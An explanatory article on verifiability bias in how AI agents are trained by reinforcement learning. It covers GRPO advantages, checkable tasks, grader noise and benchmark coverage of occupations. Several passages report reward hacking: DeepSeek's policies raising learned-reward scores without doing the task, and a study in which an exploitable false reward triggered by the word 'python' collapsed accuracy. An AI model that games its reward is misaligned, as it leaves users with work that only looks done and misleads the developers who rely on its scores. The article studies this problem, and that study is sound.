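# Verifiability bias in the tasks used to train AI agents

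## How agents are trained on graded tasks

Verifiability bias is the tendency to train AI agents on tasks, and on qualities within tasks, that software can grade automatically, rather than on those that matter most. An AI agent is a language model that carries out jobs by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, clicking through websites and searching for documents. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a very large number of scores. A program can produce them cheaply by running a test suite or inspecting a database, but someone usually has to judge a memo, a design or a piece of advice. The availability of scores therefore strongly influences which tasks agents practise.

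### Tasks, environments and rollouts

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe a task as a prompt plus a grader. The prompt describes the goal, and the grader determines whether, or how far, the model has achieved it. The model works in an RL environment, which determines what actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, and what each action does. In traditional RL terminology, the environment also includes the reward.

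*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, includes a software task based on Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The library gives a misleading error when a user removes a required column from a time series, and the prompt asks for a fix. The environment is an isolated computer with a copy of the code from before the developers fixed the fault. The policy (the model in training) reads files, runs code, makes its edits and submits a patch. The grader for this kind of task is a checker, an ordinary program that runs tests. These include tests that failed on the faulty code and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

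Barber and Denain give the example of a web task set in a clone of the rental site Airbnb, with realistic listings, prices and filters. The agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on specific dates. It receives a structured description of each page and responds with actions such as clicking an element or typing into a field, and the grader checks its final answer. When a task involves changing something on a site, a grader can inspect the result directly. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a task-specific validation program queries the cloned site's database after the agent finishes.

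One complete attempt is a rollout. Xiaomi's rollouts ran to roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. In the standard setup, which *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) sets out formally, the grader still returns a single number based on the final state of the environment or the record of the attempt. Training pushes that number up but doesn't measure what it stands for, such as a sound repair or the right flat, so the score is a proxy reward. The number can come from a checker or from a judge model, a language model acting as grader, which often marks the attempt against a rubric of written criteria. The policy is updated the same way in both cases.

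### Comparing attempts at the same task

A score of 1 is not very informative by itself, since nearly every attempt at an easy task gets one. The update therefore depends on whether an attempt did better than expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expected score with a second network, the value model. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train when the only score arrives at the end of a long attempt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has since become a common basis for training agents. GRPO replaces the value model's estimate with the policy's average score over a group of attempts at the same task.

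Each rollout then receives an advantage, a measure of how far it beat its siblings or fell short of them:

> advantage = (score of this rollout − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the Astropy task and two pass. The mean is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The passes lie 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each pass gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

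The training software raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the six failures, in proportion to the advantages. Two mechanisms limit the size of the update. The software compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated it. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference model, though not every developer uses this penalty.

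GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the policy generated in a rollout, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If a passing repair included a pointless detour or a careless edit that no test covered, the update reinforces that behaviour along with the fix. Over many groups, this effect may cancel out if the same behaviour appears just as often in failing attempts, but behaviour that correlates with passing is still reinforced, whether or not anyone wanted it.

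If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so all eight advantages are 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean of 1, and the advantages are again 0. In both cases the scores contribute nothing to the update, even though the attempts used computing time. The table gives the advantages for other numbers of passes, with and without division by the standard deviation.

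| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Pass / failure without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
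| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 / none |

Developers choose and discard tasks based on how often the policy passes them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the policy passes it about 70% of the time. Xiaomi filters out groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails. It can be this selective because each training step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 attempts.

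Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, because the standard deviation is small there. In the table, a lone pass among eight attempts counts 2.65 times as much as a pass in an evenly split group. Without the division, it would count 1.75 times as much. *MiMo-V2.6* leaves the division out and uses the score minus the mean.

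Some agents are trained with algorithms other than GRPO. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) trains web agents on synthetic sites with PPO, and the study of recreated websites uses rejection fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the attempts that the grader accepts. The choice of algorithm affects how efficient and stable training is, but the policy still depends on the grader.

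### From preference models to verifiable rewards

Before developers trained language models with automatic checkers, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model against the reward model's scores. This works for almost any kind of request, but the reward model can be wrong. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, observe that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and that they need many comparisons.

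In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model's results kept improving as the company put more computation into reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI computed the reward, but Barber and Denain describe the training material as mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

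Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of openly released models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. The method kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, consisting of school and competition mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a program could check. Other groups had already rewarded models for matching known answers, but only to improve mathematics, so RLVR was new mostly because it was part of general-purpose training. The effects were modest. For the smaller of the two models in the main comparison, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and the average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4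 to 64.8. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward gave noisier results than using the verifiable reward alone.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied the approach to a stronger base model. The company trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with GRPO, skipping the usual first stage of imitating worked examples. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

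DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that these models were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy learned to raise its score without doing the intended task. Retraining the reward models would also have required a good deal of computation and complicated the pipeline. For general requests, where it had no rule to apply, the company used reward models in the final R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. It named writing as a task that is hard to reward reliably, and left scaling reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

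### Task choice, unchecked qualities and wrong verdicts

A gap between what training rewards and what people want from an agent can open in three separate places.

A policy gets no direct practice at kinds of work left out of its training tasks, however good the graders are for other work. DeepSeek-AI applied little large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering in R1 because the evaluations took too long, and it reported no great improvement over its previous model on software benchmarks. Those tasks had checkers, but slow grading still limited their use. Advice on whether a feature is worth building is harder to include, because no test suite can determine whether the advice is right.

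Even when a task is used in training, its grader may leave out qualities that matter, called unchecked qualities. For example, two patches might fix the Astropy error, one with a few clear lines and the other with tangled code that is hard to maintain. Both pass and get +1.73, so the update does not favour the clear one. *MiMo-V2.6* reports this problem in its own coding tasks, where pass-or-fail tests do not distinguish between passing solutions by the quality of their implementation. Xiaomi uses extra computation in grading to compensate.

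A grader can also give wrong verdicts on the very thing it is supposed to measure. Tests may fail to check behaviour that the task required, or reject a valid solution because it differs from the one their author had in mind. On the rental site, two flats might tie for the lowest price while the answer key lists only one. GRPO gives these wrong verdicts the same weight as correct ones. Suppose that three of the eight Astropy repairs were correct but the tests rejected one of them. With accurate grading, that repair would have received an advantage of about +1.29. It gets −0.58 instead, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

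Whether a verdict is wrong or merely leaves a quality unchecked depends on what the task asked for. The Astropy prompt asks for an accurate error message. If the tests check only that some error appears, a patch with a new but equally misleading message wrongly passes. A stricter test would correct this, but it would still pass the tangled patch. Rewarding clear code requires a grader that assesses clarity. Even a perfect grader for code repair gives the policy no practice at deciding which features to build.

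## What makes a task checkable, and why trainers choose such tasks

Checkability is a matter of degree. A program can verify a sudoku completely and a software repair fairly well, but it is little help with a piece of advice. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, breaks the idea down into five properties:

- Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is.
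- Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: a grader can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem.

His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how fully the task has these properties. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

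How noisy a grader is depends on what counts as quality. In the same code repair task, it can be easy to check whether the fault is gone but very hard to check whether the new code is maintainable.

A continuous reward is useful because GRPO gets no signal when every attempt in a group gets the same score. If eight repairs all fail but some make three of the four failing tests pass, a reward that counts passing tests still scores those repairs higher. Wei notes that most benchmarks are pass-or-fail, and suggests averaging over many examples to get a continuous score. That average measures the model as a whole, but it does not rank two failed attempts at the same task.

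### Verifying compared with solving

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, which Wei calls "asymmetry of verification". A sudoku takes many trials to solve but only moments to check. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, can require visiting hundreds of websites, but a proposed answer is often quick to confirm. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured this gap by counting the tool calls models needed to find an answer and to verify one. Most of the search tasks were asymmetric, and the asymmetry grew with difficulty.

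Other tasks are about as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a diet would take years, even though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

It helps if a task is easier to check than to do, but training depends on how much time and computation a machine needs for each check. A computer can add 900-digit numbers instantly, so it can grade an answer by redoing the addition. Engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, and a layperson can soon see whether it works, but can't check thousands of attempts a day.

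Preparation can make a task more checkable. An answer key reduces grading a competition mathematics problem to a single comparison, and a thorough test suite checks whether code works without anyone having to read it. Cloning the rental site helps in the same way. Prices on a live site change, so the cheapest flat may differ from one day to the next, but with a frozen copy the task's author can work out the answer once and reuse it for every attempt.

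Preparation allows some of the checking work to be done once per task instead of on every attempt, which saves a lot of effort when the policy makes hundreds of attempts. It works best when the task writer can predict what a correct answer will look like. It helps only partly in Wei's example of asking for the name of a Dutch footballer, because a grader with a list of famous players still has to look up anyone missing from it. Essays are even harder to prepare for, since each new attempt contains its own claims.

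### Five tasks compared

The table applies the five properties to tasks that range from a puzzle to dietary advice.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: an almost correct grid may be far from the solution |
| Bug with failing tests | For the fault, but not for the best design | Seconds to many minutes | Yes, with enough processors | Partly: tests miss some faults and reject some good repairs | Weak: pass or fail, or a count of tests |
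| Cheapest listing on a cloned site | Yes, if the prompt settles fees and ties | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the answer key is right | Possible: the extra cost over the cheapest listing |
| Essay that needs fact-checking | For most single claims, but not for the whole | No | Only with more fact-checkers or judge models | Partly: true claims can make a poor essay | Possible: the share of claims that hold up |
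| Dietary advice | Partly: people weigh health, cost and pleasure differently | No | No | No | Yes: weight or blood pressure, for example |

The sudoku needs no answer key, because a program can check a solution by confirming that the given digits are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains 1 to 9. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) describes such puzzles as taking exponential time to solve but polynomial time to verify, so the work of solving grows far faster than the work of checking as the puzzle gets larger.

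Software repair falls short mainly on speed and noise. Slow grading held back software training in DeepSeek-R1, and it is also a bottleneck in theorem proving. *RLVP* (2026) reports experiments where the expensive GPU sat almost idle while a CPU verified each step of a proof. It addresses this by running many checkers in parallel for each GPU, so scalable verification can partly make up for slow checks.

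The essay and the diet can both be scored on a continuous scale, but the score is a poor guide to quality. An agent can raise an essay's share of correct claims by making only a few safe ones. Blood pressure can be measured precisely, but it responds slowly and depends on whether people followed the advice and what else changed in their lives. A trainer could instead ask doctors to grade the advice, which would be much faster but would measure agreement with doctors rather than the effect on health.

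### Why trainers favour checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a great many scored attempts, so each score has to be cheap to produce. The scores also have to be hard to game, because training reinforces whatever raises them. Few kinds of work can be scored this way, so developers are likely to concentrate training on those that can, which produces verifiability bias.

Training requires many attempts. One of Xiaomi's training steps used roughly 25,000, and at fifteen minutes each, a person would need about 6,250 hours to grade them, or three years of full-time work. Wei also bases his law on the need for many attempts, arguing that networks learn most when developers can make many updates and each update has a lot of signal.

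Difficult tasks also need accurate graders. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, so successes can be rare. Suppose the policy solves 2% of attempts and the grader wrongly accepts 2% of the failures. In 100 attempts there will be about two real successes and two false ones, so about half of the attempts marked as passes will be wrong. A task that nobody has yet passed may be impossible. One founder of an environment company would keep such a task only if a second annotator had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee wanted tasks with a range of pass rates, such as 0%, 5% and 30%, because the policy may start learning from the hardest ones later in training.

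Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 a rare figure for especially complex software tasks. Barber and Denain compare these prices with an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task from Mechanize, a company that sells RL tasks. If that paid for five groups of 64 attempts, each attempt would cost $7.50 in computing, and the price of the task would add between about $0.60 and $6.25. A human grader would add a new cost for every attempt. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu of Mechanize argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025) that producing more tasks on a fixed budget lowers their quality and makes the rewards less informative. Their company benefits if buyers agree, but the comparison with computing costs does give buyers a reason to pay for good graders.

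Interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one researcher called it "the minimum". A high score has to mean that the model did the task. One founder said that making a grader this reliable takes many rounds of revision. Others said that quality control was the main obstacle to producing more tasks, since supervising expert task writers is harder than finding them. Some interviewees sell environments and have an interest in stressing how difficult the work is, but researchers at AI developers raised the same concerns about reward hacking.

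The interviews offer less direct support for the claim that few kinds of work supply suitable scores. One researcher did note that tests do not identify the better-designed solutions, so even coding supplies such scores only in part. The claim could become less true over time if developers put more effort into building graders.

The interviews do support the conclusion about what developers choose. One founder said that AI laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues more broadly that verifiability is now the best predictor of which jobs AI will automate, because it determines how far a model can practise them. For practice, he says, the environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated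 process can score each one. Wei's five requirements do not include resetting. A negotiation may end in a clear price, for example, but the same customer cannot repeat it 64 times without remembering the earlier rounds. Where a task does not meet these conditions, Karpathy expects progress to depend on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other training.

### Whether ease of training is proportional to checkability

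One objection to Wei's law is that it is not a measured relationship, since he gives no units for verifiability or ease of training. His main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

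Researchers have measured the effect of noise more directly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a grader's accuracy with a quantity called J:

> J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of incorrect attempts accepted

A grader that accepts 90% of correct repairs and 20% of incorrect ones has a J of 0.7. If it scores each attempt 1 or 0, J is also how much higher correct attempts score than incorrect ones on average. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the policy moves towards correct solutions when J is positive, towards incorrect ones when J is negative, and towards neither when J is zero. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader but reaches the same final accuracy. This is close to Wei's proportionality, but only for the speed of learning and for one of his five properties.

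*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested a range of error rates on tasks graded with unit tests. The rows below show the runs in which the grader rejected correct solutions and accepted incorrect ones at equal rates.

| Rate of each error | J | Best average test score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.851 |
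| 50% | 0 | 0.781 |

When the error rate rises from 5% to 30%, J falls by more than half, but the best score falls by only 0.023. At 50%, the verdicts carry no information about correctness, so the best score of 0.781 must largely reflect what the model could already do or learned in some other way. The small differences between rows mean little, because all the runs used the same random seed and a best score doesn't show any later decline.

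Noise can also do far more damage than these results suggest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are even more dangerous. On a set of arithmetic tasks, a false reward triggered by the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another false reward, given only half the time its trigger appeared, was too unreliable for the policy to exploit.

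A task can therefore stay almost as easy to train on across a wide range of random grading errors, yet become much harder because of one exploitable flaw. This means the law can't be treated as a formula, but the argument for verifiability bias requires only a rough ordering, with some tasks much easier to train on than others. The results also weaken one reason for the bias, because a developer can tolerate a fairly inaccurate grader for less checkable work if the policy cannot learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

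### Other reasons to train on code and mathematics

Checkable tasks often have other advantages, which makes it hard to tell how much of their popularity is due to checkability. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy says coding has progressed dramatically because tests provide an explicit reward and because code is worth so much to business customers that the largest share of AI developers' staff works on improving it. Data also matters, and Karpathy has said elsewhere that coding agents do best on the kind of code that appears often on the internet. With so many examples and so much investment, coding might have advanced quickly even with poor tests.

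There is plenty of text for learning to write and strong demand for help with writing, but DeepSeek-AI still limited its use of reinforcement learning for general requests because it did not trust the rewards. This suggests that checkability matters separately from data and demand. It does not seem to be enough by itself, since one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said that these tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. These are observations about a few developers rather than a controlled comparison, but they fit a process in which developers look for valuable work and then favour the parts they can grade.

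### Building checkers for new kinds of work

Developers can make more kinds of work checkable if they spend enough money. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in training tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making pivot tables. Few of these tasks came with a ready-made test suite, so somebody had to build the software, the data and the grader. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000.

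Investors are now funding this effort. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for environments that train and test agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Halluminate, a nine-person company that builds environments for financial work, counts four leading American AI laboratories as customers and claims annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

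Halluminate's own benchmark illustrates how far this work has moved from puzzles and bug fixes. The business publication Inc. Russia describes 88 tasks, written and checked by finance professionals, that follow real private-equity deals. In one, the agent must revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. The terms change, so the agent must find the latest instructions and leave the other provisions alone. The best of seven leading models averaged 51%. The funding and the benchmark are evidence of demand for graders in such fields, but they do not establish how accurately those graders measure good work.

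Given this objection, verifiability bias delays training on work for which a grader is expensive to build, but does not permanently exclude a fixed list of occupations. It also favours the parts of each new field that are easiest to grade. The founder quoted earlier expected office tasks to "explode" because they are both valuable and quantifiable.

Spending more money cannot remove every obstacle to checking. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when people disagree about the right output for the same request, no checker that always returns the same verdict on a given output can be perfectly accurate. If half of a company's directors want a cautious presentation and half want a bold one, any single verdict on the slides will be wrong for some of them. A checker can still confirm that the sales figures match the spreadsheet, and an agent can practise getting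 those right.

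## The training mix compared with the work people do

If developers favour tasks they can grade, agents should get more practice at some kinds of work than the share of that work in the economy would suggest. Testing this directly would require knowing the mix of tasks in a leading laboratory's training set, which laboratories keep private. Researchers have instead studied public benchmarks, which are collections of tasks for testing agents. A benchmark task has the same parts as a training task, and the same environment can be used for both.

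### Mapping benchmarks to occupations

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and compared them with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. They included a benchmark if the agent acts in an interactive environment, such as a browser or a desktop, and at least some of the tasks correspond to real work. The collection includes simulated shops, office software, a small amount of physical work, and SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs like the Astropy one.

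The researchers classified work by domain and by skill. A domain is one of 23 families of occupations, such as management or legal work. A skill is one of 41 activities that many occupations share, such as getting information or coordinating other people's work. The researchers gave the language model GPT-5 each task's instructions and both lists, and it selected every domain and skill that applied. Most tasks (77.1%) mapped to more than one domain, but only 8.5% mapped to more than three.

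To save money, the team mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks. It drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until further batches added almost nothing to the range of domains and skills, and most of the large benchmarks contributed about 300 tasks each. Three benchmarks, ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop, contain 68% of the original tasks but make up only 14% of the sample. The results therefore show roughly how researchers have spread their benchmark projects across fields, rather than how many tasks exist in each field. The team also shuffled each sample 500 times and found that the stopping rule gave stable results. This test only reordered tasks already drawn, so it could not reveal anything the sample had missed.

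GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how people checked GPT-5's choices. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In an appendix, three annotators reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% for domains and 93% for skills. Agreement of about 90% is good enough to compare fields that differ tenfold, but it is less reassuring for the smallest fields. Legal work received only about 58 assignments, so a few dozen mistakes could halve or double its share.

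### How far benchmarks over-represent computing

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, gives the counts from its main chart. Counting each task once for every domain it mapped to gives 19,179 assignments. Of these, 8,622 (45%) went to "computer and mathematical" occupations, which here means mostly programming. Wang and colleagues put this field at 7.6% of US employment.

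Some other fields receive very few assignments, and a lack of computer work can't explain why. The researchers used a language model to label each occupation's tasks as digital or physical. They estimated that management is 88% digital, legal work 70%, and architecture and engineering 71%, but these fields received 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the assignments, respectively.

The 7.6% figure is hard to reconcile with official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) puts computer and mathematical occupations at 3.4% of employment. The bureau reported the same share for May 2024, the year of the study's wage and employment data. The study's chart shows 5.2 million workers in the field, which would be 7.6% of a workforce of only 68 million. The 7.6% may be a share of digital work alone, which the researchers estimated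 separately.

A field's representation ratio is its share of benchmark assignments divided by its share of employment, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match. For computing, the ratio is 45% ÷ 3.4%, or about 13. Using the study's own figure of 7.6% for computing's share of employment, it is about 6.

| Field | Share of benchmark assignments | Share of US employment, May 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
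| Computer and mathematical | 45.0% | 3.4% | 13.2 |
| Office and administrative support | 16.6% | 11.4% | 1.5 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.4 |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 0.2 |

The management figure is uncertain because the chart shows 676 assignments, or 3.5% of the total, which conflicts with the 1.4% in the text. Using 3.5% would raise the ratio to 0.5, but management would still be under-represented.

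The benchmarks over-represent office and administrative work as well as programming. More than half of their assignments fall outside computing, so the headline of The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* exaggerates in claiming that they ignore 92% of the US labour market.

Total employment also includes drivers, cooks and builders, whose main work a software agent can't do. Comparing two largely digital fields avoids this problem. The benchmarks have about 1,660 assignments per million computing workers and 61 per million managers, a 27-fold difference. Leaving out the 12% of management work that is physical barely narrows the gap. Computing workers earn $564 billion a year in total and managers $1,326 billion, so computing also gets about 30 times as many assignments per dollar of pay as management.

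### Skills and the complexity of tasks

The benchmarks also concentrate on a few skills, mainly "getting information" and "working with computers", and include little on interacting with other people. According to The Decoder, the study's chart shows 6,840 tasks for working with computers and none for guiding and motivating subordinates.

Wang and colleagues stress that the two favoured skills together account for less than 5% of employment, although the figures they give for each, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. Both totals sound misleadingly small because the researchers divide each occupation's workers among all 41 skills according to how important each skill is to the job, so the average skill gets only 2.4%. By this measure, getting information matters more than most skills. The lack of attention to the other skills is better evidence that the mix is skewed.

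*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation (2026)* classified 452 language-model benchmarks, many of which involve no agent, by the same 41 activities. It found public benchmarks for 24 activities, and the other 17 were physical or managerial. Coverage of the 24 can also be thin. "Developing objectives and strategies" had two benchmarks, one of which was the bar exam for American lawyers. The 21 benchmarks for "assisting and caring for others" include several versions of a general-knowledge exam that doesn't require a model to look after anyone.

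Wang and colleagues also estimated how complex a task agents can finish without help. They divided recorded attempts into a hierarchy of steps and counted the smallest ones. For example, "edit layout and theme" might contain "adjust title fonts and sizes". A level 1 task might be to open a particular section of an online dictionary, and a level 14 task might be to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm. They define an agent's autonomy as the highest level at which it still succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%.

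Success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex, even in software engineering, the field with the most tasks. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps, so the benchmarks provide little evidence of what agents could manage there. Agents did relatively well at reasoning and producing output, but struggled to find information and coordinate with others, even on fairly simple tasks.

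Getting information is one of the most heavily benchmarked skills, so heavy benchmarking does not guarantee competence. But the autonomy results came from different agents attempting different benchmarks, and the study did not record what those agents had practised in training. The results therefore do not establish whether the skewed mix caused the weaknesses.

### What people use AI for

The training mix can also be compared with records of how people use AI. Chat use and agent use are best considered separately, because an agent does some of the work itself, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice still has to carry it out. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its customers may differ from those of other companies.

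Coding made up 35% of use of the Claude.ai chat service in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Some of this work has been moving to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API.

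Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies what people get from their sessions, though it combines chat with Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Of all conversations, 17% produced explanations, 15% produced documents and reports, and 11% produced guidance. About a sixth produced code or other technical work. When people used these products for their jobs, they most often wanted documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%) and draft emails (7%). Most of these outputs, like the essay in the previous section, are hard for a program to grade.

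What people use agents for depends heavily on the product. According to an Anthropic analysis cited by The Decoder, software development accounts for nearly 50% of agents' tool calls through the public API, and no other industry accounts for more than a few percent. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file, and a long coding session may involve hundreds, so this measure could overstate software's share of separate jobs. In Cowork, by contrast, more than 90% of use is for something other than software development, with business operations and content creation making up about half, according to Collab365's *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026).

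People also hand over more of the work in some products than in others. In the June report, the median session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The requests were similar, so a count of topics alone would not show this difference.

*Who Delegates to AI? (2026)* examines what people set agents up to do by matching agent instructions published on the code-sharing site GitHub with 17,951 O\*NET tasks across 748 occupations. Most of the contributors are technically skilled early adopters, but the tasks span nearly the full range of occupations. This suggests that even technical users want agents for much more than programming. The matches do not show how often people use these instructions or how well the agents perform.

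Compared with this record, the benchmarks look less lopsided. Computing makes up 45% of their assignments, nearly 50% of API agents' tool calls and about 30% of Claude use overall. Benchmark makers may be following demand, but training that favours coding would also produce a lot of coding use, because people mostly use agents for tasks that agents already do well. The June report contains a hint of this pattern in management. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, and many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks.

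Use also depends on who adopts the technology. Anthropic found in an earlier edition of the index that American states with more computer and mathematical professionals use Claude more. A high share of coding therefore partly reflects how many customers are programmers. It is weak evidence of what accountants or lawyers would do with an agent that was as good at their work as at coding.

### What laboratories buy

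Barber and Denain give a closer view of the real training mix, since their interviewees build, sell or use training tasks. One researcher said that code and mathematics tasks were the most plentiful because interest in RL environments began with those subjects. Office work is growing quickly and mathematics may be shrinking, but coding is still a major source of demand. One founder has seen coding tasks move from simple repairs to environments that include a code-sharing site, an issue tracker and an editor, as in a developer's job. Interviewees also reported growing interest in longer tasks that involve several applications, and in training agents to work with a user over several turns.

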